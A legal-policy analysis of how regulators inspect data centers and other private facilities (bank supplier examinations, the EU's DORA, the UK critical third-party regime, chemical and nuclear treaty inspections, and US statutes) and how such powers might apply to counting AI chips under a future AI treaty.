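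While the examiners were in Virginia, an intruder had access to data that the bank Capital One stored on Amazon's servers. The breach lasted from March to July and exposed the personal data of 106 million people. The examiners also regulated Capital One but did not seem to know about the breach, according to the Journal's report as quoted in American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. This is limited evidence against examinations, because a check on whether Amazon could recover from a failure would be unlikely to reveal that someone was misusing one customer's account. In 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million, while Amazon paid the OCC nothing.

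A bank could not have told its examiners to read material on the premises and take nothing away, and the 1962 act is supposed to subject a supplier's work to the same examination as a bank's. Amazon nevertheless seems to have negotiated the terms of the visit as though the examiners needed its permission. When the Capital One breach became public that summer, the FDIC's chair, Jelena McWilliams, spoke of her agency's "limited ability" to examine suppliers. Four years later, in a plan for overseeing cloud services, the Treasury Department (2023) still planned to determine whether existing powers were sufficient.

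Amazon's questions about data storage seem more justified since the OCC told Congress in 2025 that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information*, 2026). On July 16, 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). It lets a bank identify material it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams and the detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the bank's systems. Examiners will then consider reading the material on site or on the bank's own machines, or accepting a redacted version. If someone breaches an agency's systems, the agency will tell the affected banks within 72 hours of reasonably concluding that their information was compromised.

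The agencies have offered banks much the same treatment that Amazon obtained in 2019. However, examiners can still take a copy if their superiors agree that supervision requires it. The statement covers supervised banks and does not mention their suppliers, but its method would suit a data center because an attacker would want a diagram of the network.

### The EU's power to enter a supplier's premises

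The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives regulators a more explicit power. It sets technology rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms, and it lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities directly oversee the technology suppliers those firms most depend on.

The authorities first collect the registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the securities authority. They then assess each supplier under Article 31 of the act. The criteria are the damage a large failure would do, the importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, how far those firms use it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. A supplier that meets the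 criteria has six weeks to object. Suppliers can also volunteer for designation. Each designated supplier gets a "lead overseer", whichever of the three authorities supervises the largest share of its financial customers, measured by assets.

On November 18, 2025, the authorities designated 19 companies:

- **Cloud, software and IT services:** Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Capgemini, Google Cloud, IBM, Kyndryl, Microsoft, NTT DATA, Oracle, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services
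- **Financial data and technology:** Bloomberg, FIS and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business
- **Telecommunications:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- **Data center space:** Equinix and InterXion

Equinix and InterXion, the European arm of Digital Realty, are colocation operators, which rent space to tenants. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists Equinix under "data centres and colocation". Their designation means that a financial regulator can enter a data center because of what the building does for banks, even if the operator owns none of the servers.

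Article 39 lets officials enter "any business premises, land or property" of a designated supplier. They may also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. The inspection can cover all systems, networks, devices and data that the supplier uses to serve financial firms, or that contribute to the service. The officials carry a written authorization stating the subject and purpose of the visit. The formal decision ordering an inspection must tell the supplier how to challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice.

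The lead overseer must give the supplier reasonable notice before a planned inspection, except in an emergency or when notice would make the inspection ineffective. The second exception is wide enough to allow an unannounced visit when officials have good reason to expect concealment, but it would be harder to invoke for a routine check of backup systems.

DORA relies on financial penalties if the supplier refuses. After at least 30 days of noncompliance, the lead overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. The maximum total is therefore about half a percent of one year's turnover. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €50 billion, that is roughly €250 million, which it might well pay to keep something serious hidden.

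The bigger threat to the supplier is losing customers. Article 39 requires the lead overseer to warn an uncooperative supplier that national regulators may make financial firms stop using it. Few cloud companies would want to lose all their European bank customers, but regulators would also hesitate to force the change. Moving a large bank to another cloud provider can take years and is risky, and regulators designated the supplier because it is hard to replace.

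The power is much weaker outside the EU, where most of the largest AI data centers are. Under Article 36, the lead overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if it cannot do its job from within the EU and the visit directly concerns services to EU financial firms. The supplier must also consent, and the host country's authorities must be notified and not object. Either Amazon or the US government could therefore keep EU inspectors out of an Amazon data center in Virginia. The act partly compensates by requiring non-EU suppliers to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation if they want to keep their financial customers. If the overseer cannot inspect a site abroad, it relies on the documents it has. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control regulators would gain over cloud providers,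 even where the list includes their EU subsidiaries.

No on-site inspection under DORA seems to have become public by early December 2026, but some may have taken place, since the authorities have no general duty to announce them.

### Critical third parties in the United Kingdom

The UK regime, created by the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, gives the decision to the finance ministry. The Treasury may designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the supplier together. They can demand information, commission an independent expert's report or appoint investigators. Investigators who need to enter the premises without permission must get a warrant, so the UK keeps a judicial check that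 DORA does not build into its own inspection procedure. (Other UK and EU regulators have entry powers of their own.)

The penalties also differ. The UK regulators can publicly censure a supplier, or restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms, instead of charging a daily sum.

The first designations came in July 2026. They covered European or British subsidiaries of the cloud companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Oversight began on July 13, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*. The companies must identify and manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during an incident, according to FindKnowDo's *UK Regulators to Begin Overseeing Systemically Important Vendors*.

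On November 17 the Treasury added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). A week later the regulators asked for views by January 19, 2027, on how to recover the cost of the oversight (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

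### Checking resilience and counting chips

A financial regulator in a data center wants to know whether the bank's systems will keep running and keep intruders out. Examiners ask whether accounts would come back up elsewhere if one hall lost power, and how soon. They also ask when the company last restored its data from a backup, who can log in as an administrator, and who would notice if an administrator did something odd. They find the answers in test results, access logs and incident reports, and by talking to on-call engineers.

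The number of AI chips in a data center hardly matters to a resilience examination, so a facility with 20,000 undeclared GPUs could pass with distinction. An inspector checking chips could likewise match every serial number in a building whose backups had never worked.

Counting chips requires more surprise than examining a financial company. Financial regulators lose fairly little by announcing most visits, because a company with two weeks' notice can tidy its paperwork but cannot build a second data center or train its staff to run one. The same notice could make a chip count worthless, because two weeks may be long enough to move servers out or bring dummy ones in.

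Financial examiners also trust the company to some degree, relying heavily on records that it selects and explains. This is reasonable when the company, its customers and the regulator all want the service to keep running. A chip count is meant to catch a company that is lying, so the inspector has to choose which machines to check.

A regulator could not simply ask its financial examiners to check a list of serial numbers as well. The 1962 act authorizes examination only of services performed for banks, and DORA ties its inspection power to services for financial firms. A hall used only to train AI models, with no bank among its customers, would fall outside the 1962 act and probably outside DORA.

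The case is less clear if the trained model is later sold to banks. EU officials indicated at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the current list, and the officials gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining. If one joined, its overseer could argue that the computers that trained the model "contribute" to the service a bank buys. That argument is weak when the training run ended months ago, but much stronger for the machines that answer the bank's queries every day.

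## Short-notice inspections under arms control treaties

American chemical companies have less power to keep out foreign inspectors than American cloud providers have under DORA. Since May 2000, teams from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague have inspected private plants across the United States, often with a few days' notice or less. They check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. The treaty had 193 member states at the end of 2024, according to OPCW (2025). A separate agreement lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit some American nuclear sites.

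The United States accepted both arrangements while keeping Fourth Amendment protections. Congress allowed companies to refuse inspectors and, in almost every case, required officials to get a warrant before overriding a refusal.

### Notice periods for chemical plants

The treaty sorts chemicals by their usefulness as weapons and their importance to industry. Schedule 1 lists nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 consists mostly of weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals made in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making weapons.

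Companies above certain thresholds must file yearly declarations, and most then become subject to routine inspection. BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* gives the thresholds, and the eCFR's *Notification, duration and frequency of inspections* gives the notice periods and other limits.

| Type of plant | Amount that opens it to inspection | Minimum notice to the US government | Longest routine visit | Most visits a year |
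|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Over 100 grams | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country (72 for a first visit) | Set in an agreement for the site | Depends on the risk |
| Schedule 2 | Over 10 kilograms, 1 metric ton or 10 metric tons, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before they reach the site | 96 hours | 2 per site |
| Schedule 3 | Over 200 metric tons | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | 2 per site |
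| Other organic chemicals | Over 200 metric tons | 120 hours before they reach the site | 24 hours | 2 per site |

Schedule 3 and other organic plants also share a national limit of 20 inspections a year. Notice is shortest for the most dangerous chemicals. Bulk producers get five days, which is barely short notice, but a chemical plant is hard to disguise in that time.

### From the notice to the factory gate

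The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 made these treaty commitments part of US law. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) notifies the US National Authority, an office in the State Department, of an inspection. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, that office must then send written notice to the owner and to whoever runs or occupies the premises within six hours of the OPCW's notification, or as soon as possible after that. The notice must give the type of inspection, the reason the OPCW selected the site, the dates and the inspectors' names. If officials cannot deliver the notice, they can post it at the site.

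BIS, the export-control agency, then asks the company to consent. The owner or person in charge may refuse "for any reason or no reason", according to the U.S. Code. If the company does not agree within four hours, BIS will seek an administrative warrant. The proceeding is normally ex parte, and the government's affidavit must show that:

- the treaty is in force, and the plant must report data and is open to routine inspection;
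- the purpose is one that the treaty allows for that type of plant;
- the OPCW followed the treaty's procedures in choosing the site;
- the visit will not exceed the yearly limits or, unless the company agrees, the limit on its length.

The affidavit must also list the areas, documents and items that inspectors want to see, and state when the visit will start and end. If it does all this, the judge must "promptly issue" the warrant.

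For Schedule 3 and other organic plants, the OPCW picks sites at random, weighting the draw by geography and by what it knows about each plant. This is a neutral inspection plan of the kind the Supreme Court asked for in *Barlow's*, but set by treaty. A US official cannot single out a company over a grudge, so the method answers the main worry about administrative warrants better than most domestic programs do.

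The timetable leaves the government time to go before a judge. If the National Authority takes its full six hours and the company its full four, the government still has 38 hours before inspectors arrive at a Schedule 2 plant. For a routine Schedule 1 inspection, it has 14 hours before they arrive in the country.

The act also makes it an offense to willfully refuse or obstruct an inspection it authorizes. Since an owner may withhold consent, the offense can sensibly apply only to someone who defies a warrant, or who consents and then obstructs the inspection.

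Even with consent or a warrant, inspectors may not look at financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the treaty requires it. They may take samples, but no sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory. The act requires an FBI agent to accompany the team to private plants and bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA from joining it. Excluding those agencies keeps a treaty visit from becoming a pollution or workplace-safety inspection that the company never agreed to.

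### What happened when the inspectors came

A visit starts with a briefing of up to three hours. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* recommends following it with a "windshield tour" of the site, on a route the company and BIS have planned to avoid sensitive areas. At Schedule 2 plants, inspectors then check the records. For a chemical the plant makes, the opening stock plus the amount produced should equal the amount shipped plus the closing stock, and the company must explain any difference. The records stay at the site unless the company agrees otherwise.

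BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) reports that BIS had hosted 67 inspections in the United States by February 2006 and believed it had fully demonstrated US compliance at every site. Inspected companies put the average cost at about $24,000, less than half of what BIS had expected in 1999. BIS (2008) was still describing a pace of about one inspection a month, and BIS later held a ceremony to mark the hundredth.

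More than 640 American sites had to file declarations in 2006. Most were organic chemical plants, which shared the national limit of 20 visits a year, so a typical plant could expect to go decades between inspections. Worldwide, the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, using 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 per inspection.

There seems to be no public record of a company refusing an inspection, or of the government obtaining a warrant to overcome a refusal. The disputes that BIS described in its 2006 review were between governments and inspectors. In the first 18 months, American officials and OPCW teams disagreed several times about how much of a site the treaty opened to inspection. Clearer definitions of a "plant" and better explanations from the inspectors resolved these disagreements. The lack of known refusals suggests that companies did not find the visits very threatening,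 especially with a government escort whose leader decides whether each request for access is reasonable. It also means that the warrant procedure has been tested little, if at all, in public.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine visits cover only declared plants. If one member state suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any site in the other's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's governing council can stop the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No national of either country may serve on the inspection team, though the accusing state may send an observer.

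*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the timetable, in which most times are counted from the team's arrival at an airport or other point of entry.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| Within 12 hours after arrival | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
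| Within 24 hours | It accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one; at sites declared for scheduled chemicals, it must have brought the team to the boundary |
| Within 36 hours | It must have brought the team to the boundary at any other site |
| Within 108 hours | It must let the team inside |

Inspectors enter a site declared for scheduled chemicals after a briefing of no more than three hours. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

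Managed access rules let inspectors answer their question while sensitive items stay covered or out of view. A company may remove papers from offices, drape cloth over equipment and log off its computers. It may also ask inspectors to visit only a certain number of buildings, provided that the inspectors choose which ones. In return, the inspected state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything hidden is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

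American law adds a much higher barrier. Under BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the company again has four hours to consent. If it does not, the Justice Department must get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe someone has violated the implementing act. The government must give the judge the accusing state's evidence or reasons, along with anything else that supports the request.

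The president can also refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The U.S. Code applies this power to inspections of "any facility in the United States," not only to challenge inspections. The treaty lets a state take measures needed to protect national security while managing access, but the state must still try to resolve the suspicion by other means. A flat refusal would therefore be legal under U.S. law but quite possibly a breach of the treaty.

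No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW recorded no requests in 2024. The American procedure for such inspections is therefore untried.

### Whether a treaty can override the Fourth Amendment

The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land". In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law that protected migratory birds under a treaty, even though lower courts had struck down an earlier bird law passed without one. If a treaty can enlarge Congress's powers, one might worry that it could also authorize searches that the Fourth Amendment forbids.

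*Reid v. Covert* (1957) largely removed that fear. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at a base in England. Under an agreement with Britain, an American military court tried her without a jury. The Supreme Court held that the military could not try her. Justice Hugo Black wrote that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power on the Congress" free from the Constitution's restraints. He distinguished the bird case because that treaty had not conflicted with any specific constitutional prohibition. Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, but a majority of the Court endorsed the principle in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a case about protests outside embassies.

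The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to make it compatible with the US Constitution. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, examined an earlier draft of the treaty. It treated inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as acts of the US government, so the Fourth Amendment would apply even though the inspectors worked for an international organization.

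For routine visits to Schedule 1 and 2 plants, Stockton proposed using the warrant exception for closely regulated industries. However, a warrantless scheme must be reasonably certain and regular, and the draft treaty set no frequency for these visits. The case for a warrant is strongest for challenge inspections because they rest on suspicion. But if a judge refused a warrant, the United States could break its promise to admit the inspectors, so Stockton thought warrants inappropriate for challenge inspections of declared plants. The study suggested extending the closely regulated exception to cover these inspections, or changing the treaty so that a state could refuse an inspection that conflicted with its legal obligations.

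The final treaty partly followed the second suggestion. A state must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations regarding property rights or searches and seizures. It may not use this clause to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. A judge's refusal would therefore not automatically put the United States in breach, although other governments might doubt the explanation.

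With that protection in the text, the Senate required officials to obtain a warrant whenever a company withheld consent to an inspection. Routine inspections would require an administrative warrant, and challenge inspections would require a criminal warrant. The Senate made this a condition of its approval of the treaty, which passed in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Congress wrote the same rule into the 1998 act.

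The timetable for a challenge inspection appears to leave enough time to get a warrant. With the minimum 12 hours' warning, inspectors could be entitled to enter a declared Schedule 2 plant 39 hours after the notice, and an undeclared building after as long as 120. If officials notify the company at once and the company takes four hours to refuse, officials have at least 35 hours to get a warrant. Police often get search warrants in less time than that, sometimes by telephone.

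Evidence is the more serious obstacle. An accusing government may have relied on an informant or an intercepted call that it will not reveal to an American court. Even a well-founded suspicion may fall short of probable cause. The United States would then have to offer inspectors a view from the perimeter, some documents and perhaps an interview, which might not satisfy anyone. Stockton's worry about a judge's refusal was sound, even if the final wording reduced the legal damage.

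### Nuclear sites and two hours' notice

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its Additional Protocol, which supplements a country's existing inspection agreement, gives the agency more information and access to more places. The United States already has nuclear weapons and did not have to accept the protocol. According to the U.S. Code, it accepted voluntarily to encourage other countries to do the same. It signed in 1998, Congress passed the implementing act in 2006, and the protocol took effect for the United States in 2009.

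The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Such short notice is practical because the inspectors are already on site, as the NRC's resident inspectors are.

The act starts with the same steps as the chemical weapons act. Officials must give written notice to the person in charge and ask for consent, which that person may refuse for any reason. They can then seek an administrative warrant without the company present. The U.S. Code allows them to choose the location based on either a general plan with neutral criteria or specific evidence that the information reported about a location is wrong or incomplete and that the location contains evidence of the error or omission.

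That second ground is an important difference from the chemical law. Because suspicion about a nuclear declaration can support an administrative warrant, officials do not need to treat the inspection as a criminal investigation. They still need evidence, but it can concern an inaccurate report rather than a crime.

For access on two hours' notice or less, the act lets officials enter without consent or a warrant "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". This wording leaves the courts to decide when such entry is constitutional. The government would have a good case at a power reactor, where the license already requires the operator to admit domestic inspectors at any time, but a weaker one at an ordinary university building that shares a site with a research reactor.

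Anyone who willfully refuses or obstructs authorized access faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation. A company that refused access for a year could owe up to about $9 million.

The United States kept several limits on what the IAEA can see. The protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a weapon. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a US official leads the escort team and decides whether each request fits the agreement. Under the Code's *Complementary Access*, the IAEA can visit places outside the US declaration only as the US government agrees. The broader national security exclusion keeps inspectors away from locations, information and activities "of direct national security significance", which the United States does not have to declare.

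### Applying the model to AI computing

Governments have not agreed on a treaty to limit AI computing, but the chemical law shows how the United States could carry one out. Congress could require owners of large numbers of AI chips to declare them, and an international body could select declared sites at random. Officials would give notice and ask for consent. If the owner refused, they would take the selection record to a judge to seek a warrant. BIS could run the visits, since it already escorts foreign inspectors and knows the chip trade. Inspectors could check chip stocks in almost the same way as chemical stocks. The number of chips in a hall at the start of the year plus the number delivered should equal the number shipped out plus the number still there.

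The notice periods would need more thought for data centers. Chemical production leaves residues in pipes and soil, and a factory is difficult to take apart in two days. A company could not empty a hall of 100,000 chips in 48 hours, but it could move a few racks, and it could stop a forbidden training run in seconds. The IAEA's two-hour rule suits data centers better, particularly if inspectors are often on site. However, using that rule without a warrant would depend on data centers counting as a closely regulated industry. An AI law could avoid that problem by letting officials get an ex parte warrant before they contact the company. The chemical act does not allow this, because it requires officials to ask for consent first.

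Monitoring the exits would also be less effective at a data center. Chemical inspectors can log the traffic and check trucks, but the treaty exempts personal cars leaving the site, and a car trunk could hold many AI chips. Someone could also send the trained model out over a fiber-optic cable, so an AI treaty would need rules for preserving network logs as soon as the inspected state received notice.

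Managed access needs the largest change. A chemical company can switch off its computer screens and inspectors can still learn what is in the tanks, but in a data center the computers are what they came to inspect. For a chip count, the operator could cover everything but the serial numbers, and letting inspectors choose a random sample of halls and racks would keep the rest out of view. Neither measure would help inspectors find out what the chips had been computing. For that they would need training records, which are probably research data that both implementing acts put off limits unless the treaty requires access, so negotiators would have to specify which records inspectors could read.

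The nuclear law is the better model when a company has declared its chips but may have misreported them. Under a similar law, a judge could issue an administrative warrant based on specific evidence of the error. It would be harder to get a warrant for an undeclared data center. If Congress copied the chemical law, officials would need a criminal warrant, which they could get only if Congress had already made the hidden conduct a crime. Power bills and satellite images might show that a building was full of computers, but probable cause would also require evidence that they included AI chips the owner had to declare.

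The security exemptions may be the hardest part to carry over to an AI treaty. The United States could have them in the nuclear protocol because everyone already knew it had nuclear weapons, and the inspections were mainly meant to set an example. An AI treaty would have to constrain the United States itself. Some of the largest data centers may do both commercial and military work, and an exemption for anything of national security significance could cover the buildings that other countries most wanted to inspect. China could claim the same exemption for its own data centers.

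## Laws that already let US officials into data centers, and the bills before Congress

Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone could inspect an American data center under an AI treaty. Several existing laws already let American officials into these buildings, though Congress wrote them to protect workers, clean up the air, control exports and supply the armed forces. Whether officials could also use them to count AI chips depends on the wording of each law.

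Until 2024, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently themselves. This rule was called the *Chevron* doctrine, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about government observers on private fishing boats. A 1976 law lets regulators require boats to carry observers, who collect data on the catch. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service told owners of Atlantic herring boats that they might also have to pay for the observers, up to an estimated $710 a day. The law explicitly provided for such charges in a few other fisheries but not for herring.

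Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts must "exercise their independent judgment" about whether an agency has stayed within its powers. An agency's view can still persuade a judge, especially if the agency has held it for a long time and it draws on expert knowledge. Congress can also expressly leave a decision to the agency. But an agency that reads "inspect records" to include opening a server rack now has to convince a judge that this is the best reading, not just a reasonable one.

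### The powers on the books

| Law | Who may come | What they may inspect | Notice | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Officials acting for the president, usually from the Commerce Department | Records, premises or property, to administer the act | No fixed period, but officials must first define the scope and purpose | A court order or warrant; for willful refusal, up to $10,000 or a year in jail |
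| Export Control Reform Act | BIS agents | Records and export-controlled items | No fixed period | A subpoena that a court can enforce, or a search warrant |
| Validated end-user program | US officials visiting data centers abroad | Compliance with the terms of the authorization | Depends on the arrangements with the company and host country | Loss of the authorization |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | OSHA or state inspectors | Working conditions | Normally none | A warrant |
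| Clean Air Act, section 114 | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or state inspectors | Emission sources, monitors and records | None to the company | A warrant or lawsuit, and daily penalties |
| Defense Department cloud contracts | Government representatives | Facilities that hold government data | Depends on the contract | Breach of contract, and possibly loss of the work |

The bank-supplier law of 1962 would add a seventh row, but it opens only work done for banks.

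### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (50 U.S.C. 4555) comes closest to a general power to inspect data centers. It entitles the president to inspect "the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of "any person", which includes landowners, operators, tenants and AI developers. The word "premises" makes clear that the power extends to physical sites, which most of the other laws leave open.

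An inspection must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the act, whose main purpose is to get industry to supply what national defense needs. Officials must also make sure that "no adequate and authoritative data" are available from another agency. An inspection to count chips would easily meet this second condition, because the government has no register of who holds AI chips inside the United States.

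The act's purpose requirement is harder to satisfy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the act to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and computing power. The threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the precision commonly used for training. The reports would have formed a compute registry for the very largest sites, but the order did not send anyone to check the reports.

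Critics thought this stretched a law about military supply. The best answer to them is a sentence in section 705 that lets the president "obtain information" for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. AI chips plainly matter to defense, so a survey of who owns them fits that sentence well. An inspection fits less well, because the section lists obtaining information and inspecting premises as separate powers, and the sentence about industry studies mentions only the first. Before *Loper Bright*, a court might have deferred to the Commerce Department's view that the study power includes inspections, but a judge would now have to conclude independently that the statute means this.

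If a company defies a subpoena, section 705 lets a court order it to testify or produce documents, but the section does not mention orders to open a building. The Commerce Department filled this gap by regulation for one part of the act, the system that moves defense orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Department officials can seek an ex parte inspection warrant under a rule much like the one OSHA adopted after *Barlow's*. The rule would cover a data center if the government had placed a priority order there, for example for computing time.

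The act may also no longer be in force. Most of its powers, including section 705, are temporary, and the renewal that Congress passed in 2018 ran only to September 30, 2025. An official who invokes section 705 in December 2026 must therefore cite a later extension or fall back on the section's own wording, which grants the power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", or until September 30, 2027, if counted from the 2025 expiry. That wording would be a poor basis for a lasting program, and a company could argue that the expiry clause ends section 705 along with the other temporary powers.

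### Export controls at home and abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4820) lets BIS "require, inspect, and obtain" records from anyone subject to the law. BIS can also "inspect, search, detain, seize" items subject to export controls and carry out "prelicense inspections and post-shipment verifications". The act contains no general right to enter premises, but it lets agents execute warrants, which suggests that Congress expected them to have one before searching a private building.

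BIS treats almost everything in the United States as subject to its regulations, including items that nobody has tried to export. An official could therefore argue that the GPUs in a Texas data center are controlled items and that BIS may inspect them. The act grants these powers "in order to enforce" export controls, so the argument is fairly strong if BIS is checking whether an American buyer has secretly shipped its servers abroad, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. It is weak if BIS only wants to know how much computing power an American developer has for training.

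Export controls on AI models may give BIS another basis for entering data centers. According to LawAI, a group that studies AI law, the administration used export-control powers on June 12, 2026 to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. If a model running on American servers is a controlled item, BIS could argue that it may inspect the machines that hold it to see who has been using the model. The statute covers items "in any form", which supports that argument. However, access logs would show who used the model better than a physical inspection would, and BIS can demand them without entering.

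A company that challenged such an inspection might get less help from *Loper Bright* than it expected. The Supreme Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that act, including its provisions on judicial review. A court could still stop an official who plainly exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it is uncertain how closely the court would examine the official's reading of the statute if that reading were debatable.

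Outside the United States, BIS conducts end-use checks, which are visits to see whether a foreign buyer is genuine or whether exported goods are at their declared location. BIS officers have no right under American law to enter a building in Malaysia or China, so they need the company's cooperation and usually the host government's. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which generally cuts it off from controlled goods unless the supplier gets a license.

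The validated end-user program lets approved data centers receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, applicants must describe their customers and their physical and network security, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. A company that refuses a review can lose its easy supply of chips. BIS created the program in 2007 for trusted buyers in a few countries and extended it to data centers in October 2024. Because BIS wrote the program by regulation and has revised its chip rules repeatedly since, the terms are less secure than terms in a statute.

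A bipartisan Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions* bill, would give the underlying license requirement a firmer basis by making BIS require a license to export certain chips, re-export them, or transfer them within a foreign country. BIS can already attach conditions to its licenses, and access for inspectors could be one of them.

The US government has more practical leverage to find out how many chips are in a data center in Johor than in one in Virginia, because the foreign company needs US permission to buy its next rack and the American company does not.

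### Workplace safety, air permits and government contracts

OSHA inspectors may enter any place "where work is performed by an employee". This includes data centers under construction and those in operation, where technicians work around high voltages, heavy racks, battery rooms and loud fans. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, state inspectors conduct these inspections under an OSHA-approved plan.

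An inspector who comes to look at electrical panels will walk past thousands of GPUs. *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) is a fairly precise guide to whether the inspector could note their serial numbers. Police had entered an apartment because someone had fired a bullet through its floor and injured the man below. An officer noticed expensive stereo equipment that looked out of place, moved a turntable to read its serial number, and learned that it was stolen. The Supreme Court held that writing down numbers already in view was neither a search nor a seizure, but that moving the turntable was a separate search and needed its own justification.

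GPU serial numbers are usually inside the server. A safety inspector could lawfully notice how many racks were in a hall, but pulling out a server to read those numbers would go beyond the purpose of the visit.

Air pollution inspectors have an even broader right of entry under the law as written. Section 114 of the Clean Air Act (42 U.S.C. 7414) applies to anyone who owns or operates a source of emissions, such as a data center's diesel generators or gas turbines. It gives the EPA "a right of entry to, upon, or through any premises" of theirs. The EPA must normally notify the state's air agency before it visits, but the state is not allowed to warn the company.

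Once inside, inspectors may copy legally required records, check monitoring equipment and sample emissions. For example, they can check whether a backup generator has exceeded the 100 hours a year that federal rules generally allow for maintenance and testing. Major sources also need operating permits, which under federal rules must require them to admit inspectors. Many data centers avoid major-source status by accepting limits on how long their generators run, though state permits can also contain entry conditions. If a company refuses entry, the EPA can seek a warrant or sue, and penalties can exceed $100,000 a day after inflation adjustments.

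Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets EPA officials enter "any premises", but only for the purposes of the Act. Read literally, the phrase includes the server hall, though the chips there emit no air pollutants. If a site generates its own power, its fuel records would give a rough idea of how much electricity the chips use, but an EPA official could not demand the hardware inventory just to improve that estimate.

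Federal contracts contain some of the most explicit language on physical access to data centers. The Defense Department's standard clause for cloud computing, introduced in 2015, requires "physical access to any Contractor facility with Government data" for audits, investigations and inspections. It adds "as authorized by law or regulation", which a contractor could argue limits the clause to inspections that another rule already allows. A more general federal clause requires contractors to open their facilities and operations to inspections meant to protect government data. Companies that handle classified information also accept security reviews, which the government usually announces but can carry out without notice.

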